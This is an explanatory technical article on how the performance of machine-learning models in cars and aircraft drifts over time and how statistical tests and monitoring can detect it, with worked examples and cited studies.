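# Stability over time of deployed AI models in vehicles and aircraft, and how it is verified

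## What stability over time means for a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a function whose parameters are learned from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Cars use such models to find lanes, vehicles and people in camera images, and aviation companies are developing them for tasks such as recognising a runway or detecting other aircraft. Engineers test a model before release on data they already have, but the model then runs for years on new data. Temporal stability means that a deployed system's performance stays within stated limits as time passes, conditions change and new versions replace old ones.

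A manufacturer might train a pedestrian-detection model on camera images from one summer of driving in one city, test it, and freeze it so that no parameter changes after release. The car's owner then moves to another city, winter comes, and grit scratches the lens. All three change the images the model receives, but the model is still the one that passed the tests. The following spring, the manufacturer sends the car a new software version, which changes the model itself even though the streets are the same as the day before.

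Instability can come from a changing world or a changed model, and each needs a different check. Engineers have to compare the model's current inputs and errors with those from an earlier reference period to detect the effects of a changing world. If the model itself has changed, they can run the old and new versions on the same cases and look for negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

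### What a new city, a winter and a scratch can cost

An object detector can lose most of its accuracy when it moves to a new city. In an experiment in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), researchers trained the detector YOLOv7 only on KITTI, a set of street images from around Karlsruhe in Germany. On BDD100K, a set of American dashcam images, its mean average precision (mAP, a score that rewards finding the real pedestrians and penalises false detections) was 11.1%, which is 56.2 points below its in-domain performance. The researchers used no pre-training, so a commercial system would probably lose less. Some of the loss may also come from differences in labelling. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets name and split their categories differently,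 so a detector's sensible answer can be marked wrong.

Models lose more performance in some moves to a new city than in others. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) describes a detector of roadside infrastructure that, in most cases, lost only a moderate amount when researchers trained it in one city and ran it in another.

A driving model's accuracy can also change with the seasons. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports how much accuracy fell when researchers changed one factor of the scene at a time and let the model drive in closed loop, where each steering decision affects the next image. Accuracy fell by about 7% on average from dry weather to rain, and by 31% both from day to night and from rural to urban roads. It fell by about 10% from summer to autumn, but by 85% from autumn to spring. Changing several factors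 together could reduce accuracy much more than their separate effects would suggest, with a loss of up to 81% when both the season and the time of day changed.

*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) names debris in storms and long exposure to extreme temperatures as causes of lens scratches. In *VALISENS* (2025), a multi-sensor system for automated driving, the mAP of the camera detector fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. These figures are at best a loose guide to the effect of scratches, because the project studied bad weather, blocked lenses and permanent imager defects.

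A software update can change how a model behaves without changing the model itself. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-cancer screening case in which a minor software update to the mammography scanner altered the images. The AI model that read them was unchanged, but the rate at which it recalled patients tripled. New firmware in a car's camera could similarly affect the output of an unchanged pedestrian detector.

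### Data drift, concept drift and label shift

Write X for the model's input, here a camera image, and Y for the correct answer, here whether the image contains a pedestrian. The world produces pairs of the two with a joint probability that factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer for a given input, and P(Y) is how often each answer is the correct one across all inputs. Any of these can change after release.

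| Name | What changes | On the road | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | P(X), the inputs | Snow covers streets that the training images show in summer | A runway detector receives images from an airport with unfamiliar lighting |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X), the correct answer for the same input | A new law obliges drivers to stop for anyone waiting at a crossing, so the same image now calls for braking | A regulator reduces the minimum distance between aircraft, so the same two radar tracks no longer count as a conflict |
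| Label shift | P(Y), how often each answer is correct | A school opens on the route, and far more images contain children | Migration begins, and far more images from an airport's bird-detection camera contain birds |

Pure data drift changes a model's inputs but not its task. *CaDrift* (2026) gives a driving example in which bad weather changes the images but not what counts as a car. Object detectors usually face this kind of drift, because the basic appearance of a person does not change. Concept drift is a greater danger for models that make judgments or decisions, because their correct answers depend on rules that people can change. It can also affect a detector when its labels are redefined, for instance if the maker decides to class people on electric scooters as cyclists.

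Label shift can do harm even when the model recognises things as well as before. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the images that contain a pedestrian and wrongly flags 1% of those that do not. On a busy street, where one image in ten contains a pedestrian, about 91% of its alarms are real. On a quiet road, where one image in a hundred does, only 49% are real, so if the vehicle brakes at every alarm, about half of its braking is unnecessary.

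The three kinds of shift overlap. A street with more children also yields different images, so label shift normally changes P(X) too. Changes in P(X) are visible in the inputs alone, but detecting a change in P(Y|X) typically requires data that someone has labelled with the correct answers, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026).

Terms for drift are used inconsistently, so suppliers' documents can be hard to interpret. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in P(Y|X). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X, Y), which includes data drift. Rotalinti and colleagues call a change in P(Y) "target drift" and classify concept drift as a change in the model, even though it can affect a frozen model. A statement that a system shows "no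 concept drift" may therefore mean that nothing has changed, or only that the correct answers for given inputs have not.

### Pace, wear and choice

Drifts also differ in how long they take. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* defines the width of a drift as w = d_e − d_s, where d_s is its start and d_e is its end. Sudden drift has a width of zero, as when a law takes effect at midnight or new camera firmware arrives. In gradual drift, the old and new conditions coexist for a while before the new ones take over, as when a city replaces its yellow street lamps with white ones, street by street. Many writers use a separate term, incremental drift, for a slow change through intermediate states, such as the fading of road paint.

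Recurring drift brings back earlier conditions, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) disagrees, reserving "drift" for unforeseeable change and saying that hotter summers and cooler winters are "not drift, just part of the concept". For a deployed model, stating the reference period mostly resolves the disagreement. The next winter is not drift if the reference data cover a full year, but the first winter is drift, however predictable, if they cover only one summer, as with the pedestrian detector above.

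Sensors age slowly, and the damage does not reverse without cleaning or repair. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how dust settles on the image sensor and leaves permanent dark spots, and how salt and humidity corrode the seals of the housing. The problem is worse for spacecraft because nobody can clean the lens. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) lists atomic oxygen, ultraviolet light and micrometeoroids among the causes of blur in a navigation camera over its working life. Blurred landmarks can make the estimate of the spacecraft's position and orientation fail. Sensor ageing is a form of data drift, because P(X) changes, but it affects each vehicle separately. Two cars with the same model and software can have lenses in very different condition, and a fleet average may hide a car whose lens has degraded badly.

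Operators can also deliberately change the conditions in which a model is used. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to operate, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Extending it from daytime to night, or from one city to a second, exposes the model to new inputs, as drift does, but the operator knows the date in advance and can test first. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, says in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning that a function approved for one airport may need further approval for another. This approach depends heavily on how precisely the developer defined the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for defining it, on the ground that developers have had no detailed guidance.

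### A claim in four parts

A claim that a model is stable can be checked only if it names a metric, a limit, a period and a set of conditions. An example for the pedestrian detector, with invented numbers, is that the share of pedestrians within 40 metres that the model finds (metric) stays at or above 98% (limit) in every quarter for two years after release (period), by day, on dry or wet roads, in one city (conditions).

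A claim that a model is stable needs to specify the metric, the conditions and the period. The detector on the quiet road is stable if judged by the share of pedestrians it finds, which has not changed, but unstable if judged by its false alarms, which are now half of all its alarms. The loss from a change of season could be 10% or 85%, depending on the conditions. The length of the period matters, and so does how finely it is divided. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians in three quarters of the year and 95.5% in the winter quarter averages just over 98%, given equal numbers of pedestrians in each quarter. It would therefore meet a 98% requirement if checked yearly, but would fail it in winter if checked quarterly.

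The limit deserves a closer look, because there is a formula that turns it directly into a lifetime. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, write A(t, τ) for the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. They divide it by the accuracy of a model freshly trained on data from τ:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The Stability Horizon is then the largest number of time steps h for which the old model still reaches a chosen fraction δ of the fresh one's accuracy:

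SH_δ(t) = max{h ≥ 0 : g(t, t+h) ≥ δ}

On satellite images of land use, with δ at 0.6, one training method gave horizons of four to six years, 5.1 on average. This limit is lenient, because a model passes with 60% of the accuracy that retraining would bring. The observation window was only six years long. The same paper also measures how long a cumulative change in accuracy takes to cross a significance threshold. By that measure, the same method lasted 6.4 years on average, with most values cut off at the end of the window.

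Two features of the formula make it awkward for safety work. First, the denominator falls when the task itself gets harder, so in a foggy year the ratio can stay high while both models miss more people. Iovine and colleagues intend this, because they want to separate a failure to adapt from harder data, but pedestrians are still at greater risk. Second, the formula takes the *last* time step at which the ratio meets the limit, even if the ratio dipped below it earlier, so a model that fails every winter and recovers every spring could have a very long horizon.

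Other definitions measure how much performance changes, regardless of how good it is. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of credit scoring, uses volatility, the average year-to-year change in how well a model ranks borrowers and how well its probabilities match actual defaults. By that measure, a model that loses one point every year for ten years is less volatile than one that swings by two points but stays within its limits.

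EASA's concept paper comes close to the four-part form. In it, EASA asks applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to guarantee that the design assumptions hold in service. The conditions come from the operational domain. In a discussion paper on its approach to AI, EASA ties evidence of safe and reliable performance to the domain the applicant has declared.

The concept paper uses "stability" in a different sense. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data still yield similar models, and a trained model is stable if its output changes little when the input fluctuates slightly, as with sensor noise. The paper uses "robustness" for the handling of adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs crafted by an adversary. Engineers can test all of these properties before release. None involves the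 passage of time, so a model that tolerates noise in every test image can still degrade over several years.

Repeatability is an even weaker property. A system is deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. A frozen model may well give the same answer to the same stored image in ten years, even if that answer is wrong.

### How a model gets into a car or an aircraft

Developers train the model offline, on stored data, and then freeze its parameters. Engineers often modify the trained model before installing it in the vehicle. They remove parts needed only for training, convert the model to the onboard computer's format and perhaps switch to simpler arithmetic. EASA asks applicants to verify that these changes have not harmed the model's properties. The model is then tested on the target hardware, released, monitored and eventually replaced by a new frozen version. For now,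 EASA does not accept the alternative, online learning, in which the parameters keep changing during operation.

This cycle exists alongside several older safety practices. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and its main standard for cars is ISO 26262. Drift doesn't fit this definition well, because a frozen model that misses people in snow has not malfunctioned. Every component still does what it did on release day. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from such insufficiencies without any fault. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the evidence is gathered at a particular time, drift can undermine it even if the safety case itself hasn't changed.

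Type approval is an authority's confirmation, before sale, that a type of vehicle meets the regulations. Europe and Japan use this system, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars. The equivalent for aircraft is the type certificate. Approval rests largely on evidence from before the vehicle enters service, so finding problems that appear later depends on monitoring. The evidence that monitoring works is limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources from many industries that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of them evaluated it in live production, and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

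Replacing the AI model in a car used to require a visit to the workshop. With an over-the-air update, the manufacturer sends new software to cars over a wireless connection, and a whole fleet can change models within days. Before the update, engineers should carry out a change impact analysis to determine which parts the change affects and which tests they must repeat. Service data from the old model support the new one only to the extent that engineers can show that the two behave alike.

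## How drift is measured, and what the measurements can prove

Live data and a reference dataset differ a little by chance even when conditions have not changed. A statistical test therefore starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed and calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If engineers raise an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 1%, about 1% of the tests run when nothing has changed will produce false alarms. A low p-value is evidence that the data have changed, but the model may still be working as well as before.

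### Comparing one quantity at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs a single number from each image, such as its average brightness. For every brightness level z, engineers calculate the share of reference images at or below z, written F_ref(z), and the same share for live images, F_live(z). The test statistic is the widest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)|

If 30% of reference images but 45% of live images are darker than some brightness level, and the gap is no wider at any other level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.15. The test makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution, but it needs values with a natural order, so it suits brightness better than road type.

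With large samples, the KS test reacts to trivial changes. If the reference distribution is exact and the n live values are independent, the alarm threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 images and 0.0043 for 100,000. A car camera running at 30 frames per second produces 100,000 images in under an hour. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) shows the same sensitivity in a banking example, where the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is only 0.15%, although few bankers would call that customer base unstable.

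The population stability index (PSI), which also comes from banking, compares the shares of different groups, such as weather conditions or bands of brightness. With q_j for the reference share of group j and P_j for its live share,

PSI = Σ_j (P_j − q_j) · ln(P_j / q_j)

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes the PSI as a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish one distribution from another, and the PSI is the sum of the divergences in both directions. The PSI is zero when all the shares match and has no upper limit. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as no substantial change. The conventional threshold for a substantial change is 0.25 according to du Pisanie and colleagues and 0.2 according to *Metric Hub*.

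Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that these levels do not depend on the sample size or the number of groups. If there are three groups, the reference proportions are known exactly and the distribution has not changed, about 8% of samples of 50 images still have a PSI above 0.1, while only 5% of samples of 10,000 images have a PSI above 0.0006. The index also becomes infinite if a group is present in one dataset and absent from the other, so a single snowy image would raise an alarm if the reference dataset had no images in its snow group.

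### A harmful small drift and a harmless large one

A model's performance can fall even when the PSI is low. In an invented example, a model makes ten times as many errors at night as by day, and the share of night driving grows from 20% to 30%.

| Condition | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 | 1% |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1% |
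| Night | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 | 10% |

The PSI is about 0.063, well below the usual alarm level of 0.1. Yet total error rises from 2.8% to 3.7%, an increase of about a third.

If clear weather falls to 0.2 instead, rain rises to 0.6 and night stays at 0.2, the PSI is 0.48, almost twice the threshold for a substantial change. The total error stays at 2.8%, because the model is as accurate in rain as in clear weather. The same can happen with real images. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used photographs of 100 objects, with one half of the viewing angles as reference data and the other half as live data. Its tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

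A different formula for comparing shares doesn't solve the problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure based on effect sizes, Σ_j √q_j · |P_j − q_j| / √(1 − q_j), with a suggested threshold of 0.1. Its value is 0.15 for the extra night driving, so it would detect the harmful drift that the PSI misses. But its value is 0.50 for the harmless change to rain, so it would raise an alarm there too.

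Engineers who know the error rate e_j in each condition can calculate the expected change in total error as Σ_j (P_j − q_j) · e_j, which gives 0.9 percentage points for the extra night driving. This works only if the error rates within each condition have stayed the same, which engineers need fresh labels to confirm.

### Comparing whole images

Weather and brightness describe only part of what a camera sees. To compare images more fully, engineers can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image so that similar images get similar lists. They can run a KS test on each of the K numbers and raise an alarm if any p-value falls below α/K, where α is the maximum acceptable overall false-alarm rate. Dividing by K, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall rate at or below α no matter how the numbers depend on one another, but makes real drift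 somewhat harder to detect.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a kernel, a function κ that is close to 1 for two similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. A common choice is κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = average κ(ref, ref) + average κ(live, live) − 2 · average κ(ref, live)

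The averages within each dataset leave out pairs of an image with itself. If the two datasets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the datasets as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. To get a p-value, engineers pool the images, split them at random many times and count how often a random split gives an MMD² at least as large as the original split did. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on no more than 1,000 live images.

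Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. Engineers label each image as old or new, train the classifier on half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be close to 50%, the same as guessing. On 200 held-out images, half of them old and half new, guessing gives more than 56% accuracy less than 5% of the time. The classifier needs enough training data, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it did badly with 100 new images or fewer.

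An advantage of the classifier is that engineers can look at the images it most confidently labels as new. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, many of these were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right compared with those in the test set, although the data was supposedly split between the two sets at random. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the most clearly new images and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. If the model does well even on these images, the drift is probably harmless.

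All these methods depend on the embedding. Many different images can have the same embedding, so drift can in principle change the images without changing their embeddings. For example, a network trained to find pedestrians might produce the same embeddings after the lens yellows slightly, and no test on those embeddings could then detect the yellowing.

### Monitoring a stream

In service, data arrive continuously and engineers don't know in advance when a change will come. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. With x_t for today's value, μ for the normal value and k for a deviation small enough to disregard, the running total is

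G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

and the alarm sounds when G_t reaches a limit h. If the normal error rate is 2.8%, k is 0.3 points and the error rises to 3.7%, the total grows by about 0.6 points a day. With h at 3 points the alarm comes on the fifth day, and with h at 6 on the tenth. The higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) describes this sensitivity to the settings as a weakness of CUSUM.

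ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, chooses its own time scale. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users need not guess how fast the world will change. It keeps a window W of recent values and looks for a point at which to cut the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. It signals drift and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

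ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where |W| is the number of values in the window and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ at 0.002, a rise in error from 2.8% to 3.7% exceeds the threshold only once each part holds about 256,000 images. The formula is so demanding because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1. Bounds that take account of the measured variance need much less data when errors are rare.

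CUSUM and ADWIN usually run on error rates, so they need correct answers for the live data. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that ADWIN accepts any stream of numbers, so it could run on the model's confidence instead. If the average never changes, ADWIN's chance of a false alarm at any one step is guaranteed to be at most δ, but over millions of steps false alarms are still likely.

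### Betting against stability

An ordinary test controls false alarms only if engineers run it once, at a sample size they chose beforehand. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), using simulated data whose true average never changed. A standard lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate at any single sample size. When they recalculated it as the data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

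Conformal test martingales allow monitoring to continue indefinitely. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use them to decide when a model needs retraining. Each new observation gets a score α_n for how well it fits the earlier data, such as the difference between the true value and the prediction. The score's rank among all the scores so far gives a conformal p-value:

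p_n = ( number of α_i < α_n + θ_n · number of α_i = α_n ) / n

where θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The monitor then bets against that even spread. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by a betting function whose average is 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. One simple choice is 1.5 − p, which increases the capital when the p-value is below 0.5. As long as the spread stays even, the capital is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. If conditions change and the p-values drop to around 0.1, each observation multiplies the capital by about 1.4, and it passes 100 after about 14 observations.

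Ville's inequality limits the chance that a gambler gets rich in a fair game. For any c above 1,

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 100 has at most a 1% chance of getting there, because a higher chance would raise the expected capital above 1. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the system's entire life.

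The capital tends to shrink while nothing changes, so a late change takes longer to detect. If the capital has fallen to 0.0001, the same run of low p-values takes 42 observations instead of 14 to raise it to 100. Vovk and colleagues address this with a version of CUSUM. If S_n is the capital after n observations, they take the largest ratio S_n/S_i over all earlier times i, as if the betting had started at the best possible moment. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will come eventually, though the average time to one is at least c observations when the alarm threshold is c. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) keeps the lifetime guarantee by giving the possible starting times weights that add up to no more than 1. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change,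 whereas with a single starting time it can grow in proportion to that time.

A martingale can also miss a change that is present from the start. It compares new data with earlier data, so changed data eventually become part of the baseline. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a harmful shift that began with the first observation, the capital did not grow. A monitor in a car that goes straight from the factory to an unfamiliar city would therefore need to start with stored reference data. In their simulations, slow harmless and slow harmful drifts also produced similar curves.

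Exchangeability can fail for reasons other than drift. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions whether it holds when a model adapts during use and also produces the scores that the monitor relies on. A frozen model avoids this problem. Even a valid alarm shows only that the data have changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats how to respond, such as by retraining, as a separate decision.

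### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal concept drift

No statistic calculated from unlabelled inputs alone can detect pure concept drift. Suppose two countries' streets, weather and cameras produce the same images equally often, so P(X) is the same in both. Only one country has a new law requiring drivers to stop for people waiting at a crossing, so P(Y|X) differs. A monitor that receives only images will raise alarms equally often in both countries. If its false-alarm rate is 1% under the old law, its chance of raising an alarm under the new law is also 1%.

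More data or a better detector would not help. The model's predictions, confidence values and embeddings would not help either, because a frozen model computes them all from the same images. In tests of a monitor for risk decisions, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found that pure concept drift did not change any label-free indicator at all. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that rank company shares, where no combination of the predicted errors does better than chance under pure concept drift.

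Label-free monitoring can still be useful because the two kinds of drift often occur together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) says label-free detectors depend on this assumption. After a new law on crossings, for example, other cars would begin to stop there, so the images would change along with the correct answer. An alarm would show that traffic looks different, but engineers would still have to discover that the correct answer had changed. The absence of an alarm would not prove that the model was still right. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, that teams nevertheless use input drift as a proxy for performance because correct answers are often unavailable at runtime.

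With labels, engineers can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound U on the model's error before release and a lower bound L_t on its average error in service, valid at all times t. They raise an alarm when

L_t > U + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the increase in error that the operator will tolerate. This ignores harmless drift, but averaging over the whole period in service can make it slow. If the error is 2.8% for a year and then jumps to 4.8%, the average takes another full year to rise by one point. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step to avoid this, which again replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average time to a false alarm.

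### Substitutes for labels

A car on the road has nobody to label its images. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* that delayed or partial feedback is a common problem in machine learning. Vehicles and aircraft produce some evidence of what the correct answer was, but each kind of evidence has its own bias.

Later camera frames can show what was in an earlier one. A shape may be ambiguous at 60 metres but clearly a pedestrian at 15 metres, and engineers can then check whether the model detected that person in the earlier frames. They can check a runway detector in the same way, using frames taken as the aircraft gets closer. This method misses people who leave the view before the car reaches them, and landing approaches that the pilot breaks off. If the same model labels the later frames, the error count will also leave out anyone the model never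 recognises.

Disagreement between sensors can be measured immediately. If the radar detects an object and the camera does not, one of them is probably wrong, though it may not be clear which. But disagreement does not reveal failures that both sensors share. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians. If they miss different people, they disagree 100 times, but if they miss the same 50, they never disagree. Conditions that impair both sensors can therefore make performance look better than it is. An aircraft can compare position estimates from a camera and a satellite-navigation receiver, but an error in the runway database that both use would affect both estimates.

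The number of times drivers and pilots take over from a system is an imperfect measure of its errors. They overlook some mistakes, and they sometimes take over for other reasons, such as impatience or a change of route. Their habits can also change. If drivers correct 80% of errors when the car is new and 40% once they trust it, the number of corrections halves while the model's error rate stays the same. This drop is dangerous because it can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

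Outcomes such as collisions, insurance claims and maintenance findings are more objective, but they arrive late and reveal only errors that had consequences. A model can fail to detect many pedestrians before one of them steps into the road. The number of collisions also depends on traffic, speed and how other people react, so it can change even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

A small number of true labels can correct these biases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many automatic labels with a few reliable ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

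error = error by automatic labels, on all unlabelled data + (true error − error by automatic labels), on the labelled sample

Suppose the camera's error rate on 100,000 images is 2.0% when checked against automatic labels from the radar. On 1,000 further images that people have labelled, the true error rate is 3.5%, but the radar labels give 2.1%. They understate the error by 1.4 points, and adding this to 2.0% gives a corrected estimate of 3.4%. Poor automatic labels make the estimate less precise but do not invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. The images people label have to be a random sample of current driving, because images from moments when the driver took over would reintroduce the drivers' bias.

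### False alarms in a fleet

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one test can overwhelm a fleet operator. If 1,000 vehicles each run a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator can expect 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the tests are independent, a single vehicle has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. False alarms also make real problems hard to pick out. If five vehicles have degraded and the test catches four, only four of that day's roughly 14 alarms are real. Leest and colleagues call the result alert fatigue and attribute it to thresholds set without knowing what is normal for the system.

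The Bonferroni correction can reduce the number of false alarms. Dividing a 1% daily false-alarm rate among 1,000 vehicles gives each a rate of 0.001%, so the whole fleet has about one false alarm every 100 days. To catch 80% of shifts of a given size in an average, each vehicle would then need about 2.6 times as many independent observations as it would at a 1% rate.

Correcting for repeated tests over time is harder because monitoring has no planned end. Engineers can give the i-th test a false-alarm rate of 6δ/(π²i²), so that the rates add up to δ over infinitely many tests. But if δ is 1%, the hundredth daily test has a rate of only about six in ten million. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections are more cautious than necessary because they don't account for the overlap between successive tests on accumulating data.

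A martingale avoids much of this problem. With a threshold of 100 in each of 1,000 vehicles, the operator can expect at most 10 false alarms over the fleet's entire life. Raising the threshold to 100,000 lowers the chance of any false alarm across the fleet to 1% or less, but detection in the betting example then takes 35 observations instead of 14.

### Detection delay and the problem of video

Detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms are competing aims, and there is a limit to how well any detector can do both. For changes that come late in a long stream, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the shortest achievable delay is approximately

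delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / KL

where KL is the KL divergence between the data after the change and the data before it. For an error rate that rises from 2.8% to 3.7%, KL is about 0.00135 per labelled image. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 images on average, the delay is about 6,800 images. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases it only to about 10,200. A rise to 10% error would take about 240 images to detect at that stricter setting. Serious deterioration is therefore much easier to catch than a slight decline.

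These calculations assume that observations are independent, but consecutive video frames are correlated. If the model misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second gives 18,000 images. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.99 and falls by 1% with each further frame of separation, those images contain only about as much information on average brightness as 90 independent images. A two-sided test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% that treats all 18,000 as independent would raise a false alarm in about 85% of stable drives.

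Conformal martingales also require exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint probability. Video frames are not exchangeable because each frame depends on the ones before it, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees a limit on the probability of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues left correlation between neighbouring time steps as an open question for their tests.

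One remedy is to treat a whole drive or flight as a single observation, for instance by recording its average brightness or its share of missed pedestrians. For MMD, engineers can shuffle whole drives between the old and new datasets instead of single images. Drives in the same rainy week still resemble one another, so these observations are not fully independent. Collecting them also takes longer. The 14 observations in the betting example would take about half a second if each frame counted as one, but a week if each drive did and the car made two drives a day.

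## Experiments on ageing models and on drift alarms

Researchers can measure ageing directly by training a model on data up to one date and testing it on data from later dates. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, did this on a large scale. They picked a random deployment date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the frozen model on data from a random number of days later, dT. They ran 20,000 such simulations and calculated the relative error of each:

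E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error. If E_rel is 2, the squared error has doubled and the typical error has grown by about 41%.

Vela and colleagues tested four types of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on each of 32 datasets. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. They kept only data without abrupt changes. All 128 combinations of model and dataset predicted well at first, but 91% degraded over time. They do not state how large a rise in error counts as degradation, so the 91% may include some slight declines.

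Some models decayed gradually, no faster than in proportion to time. Others worked well for a year or so and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between good and bad cases widened. A monitor that tracks only the average could miss this. Errors also rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even for some airport and hospital data with no visible seasonal pattern.

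Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a phenomenon separate from data drift, partly because two models could age very differently on the same data. This goes too far. The expected error of a frozen model f is

error = Σ P(x, y) · loss(f(x), y)

summed over all inputs and answers. Since f stays the same, the expected error can change only if P(X, Y) does. But the experiment does show that the same change in the data can ruin one model and barely affect another.

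### From tables to cameras

The 91% figure is weak evidence about models that use cameras or radar. A table of flight records omits much of what causes delays, so the correct prediction for the same inputs can change when an airline changes its schedule. Pedestrian detectors mostly face data drift instead. Modern detectors are also much larger networks than the models behind that figure, and they are often trained on millions of other images first.

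The seasonal result probably applies better to vehicles. When Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors followed a stronger yearly cycle and reached higher peaks. A pedestrian detector trained on data from one summer has the same weakness. A manufacturer could also use the same procedure if it had several years of labelled drives to train and test on.

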